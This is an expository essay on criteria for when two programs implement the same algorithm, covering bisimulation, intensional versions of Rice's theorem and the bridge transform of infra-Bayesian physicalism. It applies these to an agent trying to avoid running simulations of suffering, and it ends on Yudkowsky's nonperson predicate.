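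Behavioural equivalence ignores what happens inside a step. Blass and colleagues give an example with 63 yes-or-no values arranged in a tree. One machine looks up six of them, and each answer determines where it looks next. Another looks up all 63 and has a separate rule for each of the 2⁶³ possible combinations. Both reach the same result in a single step, so they are behaviourally equivalent, although the second machine does far more work. Blass and colleagues say that if the extra work matters, the machines should record it in their states. An agent that wants to prevent simulated agony would have to require this, because agony inside a single step might not change the states before and after it.

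Behavioural equivalence is undecidable if a single step can test a polynomial equation. Let p be a polynomial with integer coefficients. One machine sets r to 1 if p(x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 and to 0 otherwise. A second machine always sets r to 0. The two machines have the same transition rule exactly when the equation has no solution in natural numbers, and by Matiyasevich's theorem no procedure can decide this for every p.

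Bisimulation, which David Park and Robin Milner developed around 1980, leaves open what counts as a visible difference. A bisimulation pairs states of one system with states of another. Paired states must look the same to an observer, and whenever either of them can step to a new state, the other must be able to step to a state paired with that one. Two systems are bisimilar if some bisimulation pairs their starting states. (If only one system has to match the other's steps, it merely simulates the other.)

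If the observer sees the values of the variables but not their names, S and S' are bisimilar, because "n = 4; r = 16" matches "k = 4; q = 16" at every step. S and T are not, since S has finished while T is still adding. If the observer sees only the input and the output, and the systems need not match each other's hidden steps, S and T are equivalent too. This version is called weak bisimulation. For programs that always have exactly one possible next step, being equivalent in this sense amounts to computing the same function.

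Bisimilarity is easy to decide for systems with finitely many states. An algorithm first groups the states that look alike. If some members of a group can step into a certain group and others cannot, the algorithm separates them, and it continues until no group needs splitting. States that end up in the same group are bisimilar. A system with n states allows at most n − 1 splits. In 1987, Robert Paige and Robert Tarjan found a way to do this in time proportional to m log n, where m is the number of possible steps. This is fast relative to the number of states but not to the length of the program. With 64-bit numbers, S has at least 2⁶⁴ states, one for each input.

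Without a limit on memory, no procedure decides bisimilarity. If one system runs a machine M and shows only "running" or "stopped", and another shows "running" forever, the two are bisimilar exactly when M never halts. But if every step is visible, the agent can eventually detect that two programs are not bisimilar by running them side by side on more and more inputs for more and more steps. Bisimilarity is therefore a Π⁰₁ question for such programs, whereas the extensional criterion, "computes the same function", is Π⁰₂.

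*Execution traces and reduction sequences* (2023) makes a similar comparison by defining an algorithm as a set of traces. Under this definition, the program f(x) = x expresses the same algorithm as a differently written program that also returns "true" for "true" and "false" for "false".

### Comparing equations or running times

Moschovakis regards machines as mere implementations of algorithms. An algorithm, on this view, is a system of equations that define functions in terms of one another and of some basic operations. S has only one equation, square(n) = n × n. T has two:

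```
square(n) = sum(n, 0, 1)
sum(k, total, odd) = total                               if k = 0
                     sum(k − 1, total + odd, odd + 2)    otherwise
```

Two programs match if their equations, broken down into the simplest possible ones, correspond one-to-one, ignoring names and order. S matches S' but not T. Moschovakis proved in the 1990s that this relation is decidable when the set of basic operations is fixed and finite. But even adding an equation that nothing else uses breaks the match and gives a different algorithm.

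Under a much coarser relation, two programs are the same if they compute the same function in similar running times. Two running times are similar if, on all large enough inputs, each is at most some constant multiple of the other. S and S' are the same. T is different, because its number of rounds grows with n, while the time a multiplication takes grows only with the number of digits in n. The padded version of S, which counts a spare variable up to 3 and back down before multiplying, is the same as S, because the padding adds the same short time on every input.

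| Relation | S and S' | S and padded S | S and T | Decidable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural equivalence, with renaming allowed | same | different | different | not if steps can test polynomial equations |
| Bisimulation, with values visible at every step | same | different | different | only if the number of states is finite |
| Matching equations | same | different | different | yes, for a finite stock of basic operations |
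| Same function in similar time | same | same | different | no |

### The case against a single right relation

Blass and colleagues base their case against any single relation partly on Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The usual version repeatedly replaces the larger number with its remainder on division by the smaller. Euclid's version repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger. For 100 and 7, the usual version needs 3 divisions and Euclid's needs 18 subtractions. A child who can subtract but not yet divide can carry out only Euclid's. Even so, most mathematicians call both "the Euclidean algorithm".

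Using a simpler machine does not settle the matter, because the choice of machine can determine the answer in advance. A Turing machine that writes numbers as rows of strokes, for example, naturally divides by repeated subtraction, so both versions can become the same program.

Whether two programs count as the same algorithm can also depend on what one wants the algorithm for. Suppose a program P uses the output of a program Q as its input, and both are fast and need very little memory. One can run Q once and store its entire output, which is fast but may take up a lot of memory. Or one can store nothing and run Q again each time P needs another character, which saves memory but takes much longer. Someone programming a phone may regard these as two algorithms, while someone with plenty of time and memory may regard the difference as a detail.

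Even for one person with one purpose, gradual changes make it hard to say when two algorithms are the same. Blass sorts exam papers by dividing them into small stacks, sorting each stack by inserting one paper at a time, and then merging the stacks. This is mergesort if each stack holds one paper, and insertion sort if a single stack holds them all. Increasing the stack size from four to five hardly seems to create a new algorithm, but enough such increases turn mergesort into insertion sort, and few people would call those the same algorithm.

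A similar chain connects S and T. In this program, j is a fixed number:

```
input n
m := n − j, or 0 if j is greater than n
total := m × m
odd := 2 × m + 1
repeat n − m times:
    total := total + odd
    odd := odd + 2
output total
```

With j = 0, the program multiplies n by itself and skips the loop, much as S does. With j = 1, it squares 4 by multiplying 3 by 3 and adding 7. With j = 255, it squares any 8-bit number by adding up odd numbers from 1, as T does. An equivalence relation is transitive, so if each of these 256 programs counts as the same as the next, S counts as the same as T.

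Several replies are possible. Udi Boker suggested to Blass and colleagues that behavioural equivalence is the right relation if one cares only about the result of each step, not how the machine reaches it. Blass and colleagues replied that the two versions of Euclid's algorithm are not behaviourally equivalent and yet can reasonably count as the same. Yanofsky's relation is more modest, covering only programs built up in certain standard ways, and Yanofsky doubts that the list of equivalences is complete even for these. Blass and colleagues also mention Petr Vopěnka's alternative set theory, which lets one apply transitivity any feasible number of times but not along an extremely long chain. This would not help with S and T, because 255 links is a feasible number.

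Kavvos defines intensional equality relative to a point of view, which is a chosen way of exposing the inner workings of programs, for instance by assigning a number to each text. Two programs are intensionally equal if this exposes the same thing in both. Each way of exposing programs gives its own kind of intensional equality, and nothing in the definition makes one kind better than another.

An agent has an easier task than someone trying to define a word, because its verdict only has to fit its own values, even if other people disagree or would need a different verdict for other purposes. The chain is harder to avoid. Moyen and Simonsen point out that any yes-or-no property of programs is an equivalence relation with at most two classes, so an agent that values S but not T must draw a line somewhere among the 256 programs. The line may be as arbitrary as a voting age, which is a flaw,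 but the criterion is still usable.

### A distance between programs

An agent might prefer to measure how different two programs are. *A metric on programs computing the same function* (Doubrovinski, 2025) defines a distance using mechanical rewritings that never change the function computed, whatever program they are applied to. The complexity of a rewriting is roughly the length of the shortest program that carries it out, and a chain of rewritings is as complex as its most complex rewriting. The distance between two programs is the complexity of the simplest chain that turns one into the other. Renaming variables is a simple rewriting, so S and S' are close.

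Putting two programs in one text does not make all programs for the same function close. Suppose that a text has two parts and a switch that determines which part the machine executes. One could start with a program in the active part, type another into the idle part one character at a time, and then flip the switch. Each keystroke is a simple rewriting that leaves the function unchanged. But flipping the switch is not allowed, because it would change the function computed by any text whose two parts disagree. A rewriting that flips the switch only when the parts agree has to contain information about which programs compute the same function.

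Programs for squaring can be arbitrarily far apart. Only finitely many rewritings fall below any given complexity limit, and no sound list of rewriting rules links S to every squaring program.

The distance is not much use for S and T, however. A rewriting that replaces the exact text of S with that of T, and leaves every other text alone, never changes the function computed and takes only a few lines to write. The distance between any two programs is never much greater than the combined complexity of their texts, so two short programs are always close, however differently they work. The distance does not solve the problem of gradual change either, because "Increase j by 1" is a simple rewriting, and using it 255 times makes the chain no more complex than using it once.

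An agent could not calculate the distance anyway. Doubrovinski proves that for squaring, or any other function defined on infinitely many inputs, even a procedure with a halting oracle cannot estimate the distance to within a constant factor.

### Similar running time does not help

In 2008 Andrea Asperti proved a version of Rice's theorem that takes running time into account. It concerns sets of programs called complexity cliques. If a complexity clique contains a program, it also contains every other program that computes the same function in a similar running time. Asperti showed that every complexity clique is undecidable, except the empty set and the set of all programs.

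The proof uses the same program P as the general proof of Rice's theorem. P runs M until M halts, then runs a program A on the input n. Suppose that a clique contains A but none of the programs that run forever on every input. (If it does contain those, the proof uses its complement, which is also a clique.) If M halts after, say, a million steps, P takes about a million steps longer than A on every input. This fixed delay multiplies the running time by at most a constant, so P belongs to the clique. If M never halts, P runs forever on every input and does not belong to the clique. A test for the clique would therefore solve the halting problem.

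The program that simulates an hour of agony and then squares its input has this form. The simulation takes the same time on every input, so the program belongs to every complexity clique that contains S. Adding running time to the criterion therefore doesn't help an agent that wants to prevent agony. The criterion remains undecidable and still cannot distinguish S from the program that simulates agony.

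In *Intensional Kleene and Rice theorems for abstract program semantics* (2022), Baldan, Ranzato and Zhang apply the same ideas to sorting. Mergesort takes time on the order of n log n to sort n items, and insertion sort takes time on the order of n². No procedure can decide whether a program sorts its input in time on the order of n log n, or even whether a program, whatever it computes, takes at most a constant multiple of n log n steps.

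### Which criteria the theorems cover

The recursion theorem gives a more general reason for these failures. Let Q be any test that always returns "yes" or "no", whether it examines the text, the process or anything else. Suppose Q accepts a program A and rejects a program B. Then someone can write a program that runs Q on its own text, then runs B on its input if Q returns "yes" and A if Q returns "no".

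The program starts with a preamble, the run of Q, which is the same for every input. If Q accepts the program, the program then runs exactly the steps of B, which Q rejects. If Q rejects it, it runs exactly the steps of A, which Q accepts. So if a decidable criterion accepts some programs and rejects others, there is some program whose verdict changes when a finite preamble is put in front of it.

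Moyen and Simonsen (2019), in *More Intensional Versions of Rice's Theorem*, prove that a criterion is undecidable if, for some programs A and B, it accepts every program equivalent to A and rejects every program equivalent to B. "Equivalent" can refer to many relations between programs, provided the relation meets one condition. For any two programs A and B, there must be a mechanical way to turn each text x into a program σ(x) such that no decidable set contains every x for which σ(x) is equivalent to A and excludes every x for which σ(x) is equivalent to B.

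A natural choice for σ(x) is a program that runs x on input 0, then behaves like A if the output is 0 and like B if it is 1. No decidable set C can contain every program that outputs 0 on this input and exclude every program that outputs 1. By the recursion theorem, some program outputs 1 if its own text is in C and 0 otherwise, so C either contains a program that outputs 1 or excludes one that outputs 0. The condition therefore holds for a relation that ignores the work of running x, provided that the relation suitably handles programs x that output neither 0 nor 1.

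The theorem does not require the criterion to treat all equivalent programs alike. This matters for an agent that is willing to forbid some harmless programs in order to be safe. Suppose it adopts a decidable ban that covers every program equivalent to a certain simulation of agony. By the theorem, the ban must also forbid at least one program equivalent to S, and likewise for every other harmless program.

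Baldan and colleagues prove that Moyen and Simonsen's condition is necessary as well as sufficient. If every criterion of the kind described is undecidable for a given relation, then a suitable σ exists, such as the one that leaves each text unchanged.

They also give conditions that are easier to check. An abstract semantics, in their sense, assigns each program a function that records something about its runs, such as the output, the number of steps or both. It also specifies when two of these records are equivalent. A non-trivial criterion that depends only on the record, up to equivalence, is undecidable if the semantics meets two conditions:

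- **Joining programs:** There is a mechanical way to join a program that produces a value to another program that uses it. The record of the joined program is equivalent to the record of the program that uses the value, run with the value already supplied.
- **A fair interpreter:** Some interpreter can run every program in such a way that its record is equivalent to that of the program it runs.

Under the condition on joining, the effort of producing the value does not count. Whether a fair interpreter exists can depend on the type of machine. For records of running time, single-tape Turing machines have a fair interpreter, but multi-tape machines apparently do not. Baldan and colleagues show that the interpreter is not needed if the semantics respects a simple choice between two programs and ignores unused variables.

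Under the two conditions, a version of the recursion theorem holds. For any mechanical way of transforming programs, some program and its transformed version have equivalent records. One consequence is that no optimizer can make every program faster by more than a constant factor, even if it is free to change what the programs compute.

The results also cover relations between variables partway through a run. In the loop of T, for instance, the variable odd is always one more than twice the number of completed rounds. Baldan and colleagues consider flowcharts that can set a variable to 0, copy a variable, add 1, and continue along a path only if two values are equal. Even for these, no procedure can decide whether a given non-trivial relation holds at a given point. The flowcharts cannot directly test whether x and y are different, but they can detect a difference by following several paths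 at once. A new variable z starts at x + 1 on one path and at y + 1 on another, and repeatedly increases by 1. If x and y differ, z reaches the larger value on one of the paths, but if they are equal, z starts above both and never reaches either.

### What escapes, and at what price

Some criteria do not meet these conditions. Baldan and colleagues give the example of the number of different variables a program accesses during a run. This number is defined even if the program never halts, but the condition on joining requires a program's record to be undefined if the program waits forever for a value.

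This criterion is still undecidable. A universal program can run any program M using a fixed number of variables, v. For each M, there is a program that accesses all v variables, runs M using only them, and then accesses one more. It accesses more than v variables exactly when M halts, so no procedure can decide whether a program accesses more than v variables.

Any criterion that depends only on a fixed number of steps on a given input is decidable, such as "runs for at least seven steps on input 1776". For example, the agent can check whether a program enters a forbidden state within the first billion steps. But anyone can evade this test by adding an idle loop that counts to a billion, which delays the program by only one second on a computer that performs a billion steps a second. Checking ten billion steps raises the necessary delay to ten seconds, but the test also takes ten times as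 long.

The limit can sometimes grow with the input. David Gajser showed in 2015 that a procedure can verify that a single-tape Turing machine always stops within a given limit if the limit is reasonably simple to compute and grows more slowly than n log n, where n is the length of the input. No procedure can do this for limits that grow at least as fast as n log n. Single-tape machines that satisfy the slower limits can recognize only patterns that a machine with a fixed amount of memory could recognize.

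An agent may also be able to decide whether a program matches S step by step, ignoring names. S finishes after one multiplication, so only the first few steps of the other program matter. There are infinitely many inputs, but if each step does only simple arithmetic and comparisons, algebra can settle the question for all large inputs at once. Adding a single idle line at the start breaks the match. Someone who values S may be content to reject the padded version and look for another copy of S. But for an agent trying to stop a simulation of agony, a version with an idle line at the start is just as bad.

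Decidable criteria can also come from the form of the text. In 1992, Stephen Bellantoni and Stephen Cook described a language in which every program runs in polynomial time and every function computable in polynomial time has a program. An agent that accepts only programs in this language can be sure that they all run in polynomial time. But it will reject any polynomial-time program that breaks the language's rules, even if the program computes the same function as one it accepts. A better-designed language would not completely solve this problem, because by the theorem of Baldan and colleagues, any decidable test that accepts only polynomial-time programs must reject some program that squares its input about as quickly as S.

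## How infra-Bayesian physicalism counts equivalent programs

Infra-Bayesian physicalism starts from an agent's beliefs about program outputs and the physical world, whereas the criteria discussed so far start from a program and judge it. It uses those beliefs to work out which outputs the world determines. If the agent is certain that two programs have the same output, a world that determines one output also determines the other, so running either program counts as running both.

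Kosoy and Appel developed the theory in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* to let an agent locate itself in the physical world, not to value programs by the functions they compute. The agent looks for places where the universe runs the agent's own program. This requires a definition of what it means for a universe to run a program, and the definition applies to every program.

### Outputs, physical states and beliefs

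The theory has four basic ingredients:

- **R** is a finite set of programs. Each has its input already fixed, so S on input 3 and S on input 4 are different members of R.
- **Σ** is a finite set of possible outputs, such as 0 and 1.
- **Γ = Σ^R** is the set of computational universes. A computational universe assigns an output to every program in R, so two programs with one-bit outputs give four computational universes.
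- **Φ** is a finite set of possible physical states. A state can be an entire history of the world.

Nearly all computational universes are mathematically impossible. For example, 7 × 9 is 16 in some of them. The agent needs them to represent possibilities it cannot yet rule out, because it does not know every program's output in advance.

A hypothesis is a joint belief about computational universes and physical states. An ordinary Bayesian agent would express it as one probability distribution over pairs (y, x), where y is a computational universe and x is a physical state. An infra-Bayesian agent uses a set of distributions and judges each course of action by the worst expected loss that any of them gives. If the distributions disagree about the probability of an event, the agent has Knightian uncertainty about it. (The sets also contain contributions, which are like distributions except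 that their weights can add up to less than 1. If a contribution is in the set, so is every smaller one.)

A computational universe assigns an output to every program, including programs that never halt. The root-finder never halts on the input 5, yet it outputs 2 in some computational universes and 7 in others. In effect, each computational universe specifies what the root-finder outputs *if* it halts. Kosoy told Filan that this was a worry at first but turned out not to matter. The agent never gets any evidence about the output of a program that never halts, so it stays uncertain about an output that does not exist, and nothing that happens in the world can prove it wrong.

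This works because the agent never has to find out which programs halt. But it also means a program that simulates agony forever without outputting anything will not show up as running. An agent that cares about such a program can add programs to R that output the state of the simulation after one step, two steps and so on, since each of these halts.

Rice's theorem does not apply directly either, because R is finite and a finite table of answers can decide any question about its members, though the agent may not have the correct table. The question "Does this program compute squaring?" cannot be asked in full, because R contains S on only finitely many inputs.

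Kosoy and Appel used finite sets to keep the mathematics simple and intended to drop the restriction later. If R contained every program on every input, Rice's theorem would limit the agent's beliefs, because no computable agent could always decide correctly whether two programs agree on all inputs. The agent could still have weaker beliefs that identify some equivalent programs and leave others open.

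### When the universe runs a program

Informally, the universe runs a program if the physical world would look different if the program's output were different. If the world would look the same either way, the agent has no reason to think the program is running.

Some cases are intermediate. Suppose that a program outputs one bit, that the agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about it, and that a faulty screen shows the correct bit with 90% probability. The screen then shows 1 with 90% probability if the output is 1, and with 10% probability if the output is 0. These two distributions overlap by 10% on each reading, or 20% in all. This is equivalent to the screen showing a random bit 20% of the time and the correct bit the rest of the time. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism proofs part I*, an appendix to the original article, proves that the overlap is exactly the highest probability the hypothesis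 allows for the program not running, so here the program runs with at least 80% probability.

With several programs, the agent has to track which combinations of outputs remain possible. The theory does this with a set α of the computational universes that the physical state leaves open. A fact about outputs is manifest if it is true in every member of α. A program's output is therefore manifest if all members of α agree on it, and more facts are manifest when α is smaller.

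The bridge transform turns a hypothesis Θ about pairs (y, x) into a belief about triples (y, α, x). A contribution over triples belongs to the transform if it passes two tests:

1. It gives weight only to triples in which y belongs to α.
2. Choose any function s from computational universes to computational universes. Replace y with s(y) in every triple, delete the triples in which s(y) is not in α, and then ignore α. The weights that remain on the pairs (s(y), x) must form a contribution in Θ.

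If physics does not distinguish between the members of α, the agent should be able to swap one for another without contradicting its hypothesis. The second test makes this idea precise.

An agent's loss function assigns a number to each pair (y, α), so it can depend on what programs output and on which outputs are manifest, but not directly on the physical state.

### Two programs and one screen

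Let p be a program that runs S on the input 3,141 and outputs the tenth binary digit of the result, counting from the right. Let q do the same with T. The square of 3,141 is 9,865,881 and the digit is 1, but the agent has not worked this out. A machine runs p and shows its output on a reliable screen, while no machine runs q.

There are four computational universes. Write 10 for the one in which p outputs 1 and q outputs 0, and so on.

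Suppose first that the agent is sure p and q agree, perhaps because it has seen the algebraic proof that S and T compute the same function. It allows only two pairs: 00 with a screen showing 0, and 11 with a screen showing 1. It has complete Knightian uncertainty about which pair is real.

Proposition 2.7 states that if the bridge transform gives weight to a triple (y, α, x), then the hypothesis allows each member of α together with x. To prove this, let y′ be any member of α and let s send every computational universe to y′. Then s moves the weight on (y, α, x) to (y′, x), and the second test requires the hypothesis to allow this.

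When the screen shows 1, the only computational universe the agent allows is 11. So α must be {11}, and q's output is manifest even though no machine has added up any odd numbers.

Proposition 2.15 shows more generally that if the outputs of some programs are functions of the outputs of others, the agent can compute the bridge transform without the dependent programs and fill in their outputs afterwards. Here q depends on p, so the agent can begin with p alone. If the screen shows 1, the set for p is {1}, which becomes {11} when we add q. If the machine is off and the screen is blank, the set for p can be {0, 1}, which becomes {00, 11}. So q's output is manifest exactly when p's is, and when the screen is blank, their agreement is manifest even if neither output is.

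Now suppose the agent has no idea whether p and q agree. It allows four pairs, because q may output either 0 or 1, whatever the screen shows. If the screen shows 1, Proposition 2.7 implies that α contains at most 10 and 11. Since p outputs 1 in both, p is manifest.

The proposition limits how large α can be but does not show that α can be {10, 11}. To show that, we apply the definition to the contribution that puts all its weight on the triple with y = 11, α = {10, 11} and a screen that shows 1. If a function s sends 11 to a member of α, the result is a pair that the agent allows. If s sends 11 to something outside α, the test deletes all the weight, and every hypothesis allows a contribution with no weight. The contribution passes both tests, so q need not be manifest.

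| What the agent is sure of | Screen | Largest possible α | Must p be manifest? | Must q be manifest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p and q agree | shows 1 | {11} | yes | yes |
| nothing about q | shows 1 | {10, 11} | yes | no |
| p and q agree | blank | {00, 11} | no | no |
| q outputs 1 | blank | {01, 11} | no | yes |

The output of q can remain open only if the agent's uncertainty is Knightian. If the agent assigns a probability of exactly 99% to p and q agreeing, whatever p outputs, then q is always manifest. If α sometimes left q's output open, some function s could move weight from disagreement to agreement and push the probability of agreement above 99%, which the hypothesis rules out. A precise probability of 50% would have the same effect. If the agent instead allows any probability of disagreement from 0 to 5%, q's output can remain open with a probability of up to 5%.

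Running a program twice makes no difference to the manifest facts. If the agent is sure that p and q agree, running q on a second machine alongside p adds nothing to them either. Kosoy defended this to Filan by arguing that the number of copies of a program is not a well-defined quantity. Two servers running the same program seem to run two copies of it, whether they are in different rooms or side by side. But a single computer may also compute every byte twice to guard against errors from cosmic rays, and it is unclear whether that makes two copies or one.

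### Sameness depends on what the agent knows

The strangest case is the last row of the table, where the agent has already worked out that q outputs 1. Its hypothesis then excludes every computational universe in which q outputs 0. By Proposition 2.7, no α can contain any of those universes, so q is manifest even if every computer in the world is off. Any fact about outputs that the agent is certain of is manifest in every physical state, so an agent that knows 7 × 9 = 63 has to treat the program that computes 7 × 9 as running in every physical state.

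This limits what the agent can want. It cannot prefer a world in which something computes 7 × 9 to one in which nothing does. Kosoy gives the example of an agent that wants a nice bath. It can have that preference only while it is uncertain how its own program would respond to the bath. If it knew the exact response, the computation would count as running whether or not there was a bath.

Whether two programs count as the same also depends on what the agent knows. An agent that wants q to run but knows nothing about q cannot be sure that a machine running p is enough. After it learns the algebraic proof, it is sure that the machine gives it what it wants, even though the machine has not changed.

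Renaming variables does not fool such an agent, because it can easily know that S and S' have the same outputs, and padding does not fool it either. But someone could obfuscate T so well that the agent cannot connect the obfuscated program to q, and then a machine that runs that program need not make q manifest. The theory therefore treats programs as the same when the agent is certain that their outputs agree, which can leave out many programs whose outputs do agree.

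The agent knows that the program that simulates an hour of agony and then squares its input has the same output as S. A machine that runs S therefore makes that program's output manifest too, which seems to imply that running S is as bad as simulating the agony.

It does not, provided that the loss function is about the right programs. The loss should depend on the simulated person's state at each moment, since the final square is harmless. R can contain programs that output those states. A machine that carries out the simulation stores the states in its memory, so its physical state depends on those outputs. The agent learns nothing about them from the output of S, so they need not be manifest when only S runs.

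Kosoy and Appel build their own examples this way. In one, an agent wants gliders, small moving patterns in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules. The relevant programs compute a cell's state from the earlier states of the cells around it. A piece of history counts as real only if it includes all the earlier cells that its later cells depend on, and if the programs produce exactly those states under every member of α. The agent therefore cares about a whole network of intermediate results.

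An agent that prefers adding odd numbers to multiplying could try the same approach, but it could distinguish S from T only by intermediate results that it has not already worked out. For example, it could put programs into R for the totals that T reaches after 1,000 rounds, 1,001 rounds and so on. A machine that runs T on 3,141 computes these totals, while one that runs S does not. However, the total after k rounds is k², so an agent that already knows these squares will find the totals manifest in every world.

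### Are manifest facts objective?

Kosoy and Appel noticed that this looks subjective. They wanted a theory that gives no observer a privileged position, but a fact becomes manifest once it is part of a hypothesis, and a hypothesis seems to be only what some agent believes.

As a possible reply, they suggest that an agent that has learned a fact is itself part of the physical world, so the world now contains a record of the fact. Another agent that knows the first is rational should agree that whatever the first learns becomes manifest.

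The example of p and q shows how this could work. Suppose Alice has checked whether p and q agree and written the answer in a notebook. Bob does not know what she found, but knows that she is reliable. For Bob, the physical state now includes the screen and the notebook. If the screen shows 1 and the notebook contains "agree", α can only be {11}. If the notebook contains "disagree", α can only be {10}. Either way q is manifest, so Bob agrees with Alice that q is running, even though he does not know what it outputs.

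This agreement depends on Bob knowing about the notebook. If he has never heard of Alice, his hypothesis may leave q open while hers does not. The paper claims only that manifest facts may be objective in some sense, and proposes looking for theorems about when physicalist agents must agree.

Under this reply, whether two programs count as the same also depends on events that seem irrelevant. A physical state can be an entire history, so Alice's notebook counts even if she writes in it a century after the machine is gone. Whether the machine made q manifest would then depend on what someone proved long afterwards. A defender can answer that "manifest" describes what the whole history determines, not what happens inside one machine. That is consistent, but most people mean something else when they ask whether a machine is running a program.

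### Wanting a program not to run

In the original theory, an agent cannot want a program not to run, because under the monotonicity principle, making more facts manifest (roughly, running more programs) can never increase the agent's loss.

The principle follows from the bridge transform. If the transform allows a set α, it also allows every smaller set that still contains the actual computational universe. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism proofs part I* derives this from the second test, which is easier to pass when α is smaller because it deletes more weight. The agent can therefore never be certain that a program is not running, although it can be certain that one is.

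Suppose the agent knows nothing about q and has a loss of 1 if q is manifest and 0 otherwise. When the screen shows 1, α may be {10, 11}, which gives a loss of 0, but it may also be {10} or {11}, which gives a loss of 1. The agent plans for the worst case, so its loss is 1. It would also be 1 if the agent unplugged the machine or did anything else, so the agent's dislike of q has no influence on its choices.

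Kosoy explained to Filan that any description of the world may leave out finer details. A description in terms of tennis balls leaves out atoms, and one in terms of quantum fields may leave out something smaller still. For all the agent knows, those smaller details encode a great many suffering people. The agent cannot rule this out, much as no procedure can confirm every harmless program as harmless, but the cause is different. The Rice–Shapiro theorem is about programs whose text we have, whereas here the agent may have missed a program altogether.

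The principle has consequences that few people would accept. If a selfish agent can have only two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room, then having neither must be at least as bad as having either one, and having both must be at least as good as having either one. So death is the worst outcome, however unpleasant the rooms are. For agents that care about others, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything they care about, and adding a separate world full of misery never makes things worse.

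Kosoy and Appel called this odd and considered several responses. Humans may not be perfect physicalists, since evolution did not require it. People who prefer death to some kinds of life may be giving some probability to an afterlife. The formalism may be wrong, or perhaps we should accept its conclusions. The second response does not help an agent that wants to prevent simulated agony, because that preference is about someone else's experience, not what follows the agent's own death.

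Ogren's 2025 version of the theory, for which Kosoy supplied the mathematics, removes the principle by changing the bridge transform. The new transform keeps only the maximal contributions from the original, those whose weight cannot move to larger sets α. It then adds whatever the function test produces from them, along with mixtures and smaller contributions. As a result, a program runs only if the hypothesis requires it to.

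In the example, if the agent knows nothing about q and the screen shows 1, the new transform allows only α = {10, 11}. The agent is now certain that q is not manifest, and its loss is 0. If it is sure that p and q agree, α is still {11} and its loss is 1. So the agent can want q not to run, and it then has a reason to unplug a machine that runs p.

The new transform still treats programs as the same if the agent knows they agree. If α contained 10, the function test would require the hypothesis to allow 10, but the hypothesis of an agent that is sure the programs agree does not allow it. The transform also adds a rule that if one program's output determines whether another will run, the first program has to be running too.

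The change has a drawback that was anticipated in the original work. In the original version, learning more can only narrow down the possible sets α. In the new version, learning more can lead an agent to a conclusion it had ruled out. An agent that knows nothing about q is certain that q is not manifest, but after learning that p and q agree, it is certain that q is manifest when the screen shows 1. Kosoy still thinks that an agent can learn that a program is running but cannot confidently learn that one is not, and that this limits what anyone can prove about how well such agents learn.

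An agent that dislikes q also has a reason not to prove that p and q agree, because writing down the proof while the screen shows p's output would make q manifest. This is absurd if q computes a digit of a square, but closer to what one would want if q simulates a person in agony, because working out the person's every response may amount to running the simulation. Ogren presents this as an advantage because the agent can use rough methods to predict that an experience would be unpleasant, and avoid the detailed simulation that would make the experience real.

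But the theory doesn't distinguish between learning an output by simulating a person and learning it by a short proof. An agent that avoids both may also learn too little about the world. Ogren suggests that the agent might have to ignore harm from computations on one trusted computer so that it can experiment freely there. That would reintroduce the simulated suffering the agent was supposed to prevent.

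### The cost of computing the bridge transform

Little is known about how hard the bridge transform is to compute. Kosoy and Appel say that researchers may need to understand its computational complexity before they can analyse agents with limited resources.

Applying the definition directly is feasible only for the smallest examples. Two one-bit programs give 4 computational universes, 16 sets α and 256 functions s. Ten one-bit programs give 1,024 computational universes, about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ sets and about 3.5 × 10³⁰⁸² functions.

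By Proposition 2.15, the agent can leave out any program whose output it can calculate from the others. If it knows that all ten programs agree, only 2 computational universes and 4 sets remain. But it must first discover such equivalences, and that can take a great deal of computation.

When Filan asked in 2022 whether anyone could compute what such an agent would do, Kosoy answered that it depends on the range of hypotheses the agent begins with, as it does for ordinary learning agents. Nobody can compute an ordinary agent's best course of action if it considers every computable hypothesis, but a fast algorithm exists if it considers only worlds with a small number of states and simple rules. Kosoy had very preliminary results suggesting that some infra-Bayesian problems are about as hard as their ordinary counterparts, but described the general question as wide open. These results are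 about choosing actions, and do not establish how hard the bridge transform itself is to compute.

No method for finding out which outputs must be manifest is likely to be fast for every hypothesis. Suppose the agent stores its hypothesis as a circuit that checks whether a given computational universe is possible. Let C be any circuit with one output bit, and let R contain one program for each input bit of C and another program, r. The agent believes that r outputs 0 unless the other programs' outputs make C output 1, in which case r may output either 0 or 1. It believes nothing else about the outputs, and thinks that none of them affects the physical world. If C never outputs 1, the hypothesis implies that r outputs 0, so r's output must be manifest, but it need not be if C sometimes outputs 1. A method that was fast for every hypothesis would therefore solve Circuit-SAT quickly.

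A bounded agent can avoid this difficulty by using weaker hypotheses that leave more outputs undetermined, but it will then miss some equivalences that a more powerful agent would recognize. In the original theory, this leaves the agent unsure whether the programs are running, while in Ogren's version it may be certain that they are not.

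## Tests that may answer "don't know", and proofs

Rice's theorem rules out procedures that correctly answer "yes" or "no" about every program, so a bounded agent cannot always find out whether two programs are equivalent. The agent can still use a one-sided test, which answers either "definitely not" or "don't know" and is never wrong when it answers "definitely not".

For example, a test can run a program on each input from 0 to 1,000 for up to a million steps. If any output isn't the square of its input, the test answers "definitely not squaring". Otherwise it answers "don't know". A doubling program gets "definitely not squaring", because it outputs 2 on input 1. S and T get "don't know", as does a program that squares inputs up to 1,000 and outputs 0 for larger ones.

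The test also answers "don't know" about a program that idles for two million steps and then doubles its input, although this program computes the same function as the doubling program that the test rejects. Every useful one-sided test gives different answers for some pair of programs that compute the same function, even when the property being tested depends only on the function. This is because the programs that get "definitely not" form a decidable set, and by Rice's theorem a decidable set that contains some programs but not all must contain one program and leave out another that computes the same function.

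Rewriting programs weakens such a test less than it weakens a ban on an exact text. Padding a doubling program can change the test's answer from "definitely not" to "don't know", but no rewriting of S that still squares will ever get "definitely not". As with a list of accepted texts, rewriting can stop the agent from running some harmless programs but cannot make it run a forbidden one.

### Clearing programs that are not people

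Yudkowsky proposed a test of this kind in 2008 to keep an AI from accidentally creating people by modelling them too well. The test, called a nonperson predicate, returns "definitely not a person" or "don't know" for each program, and the AI runs only the programs that get the first result.

A nonperson predicate must never classify a person as a nonperson, and it must classify enough useful programs as nonpersons for a capable AI to work with. Without the second requirement, the rule "Rocks are okay, everything else might be a person" would be good enough, as Yudkowsky (2015) points out in *Nonperson predicate*.

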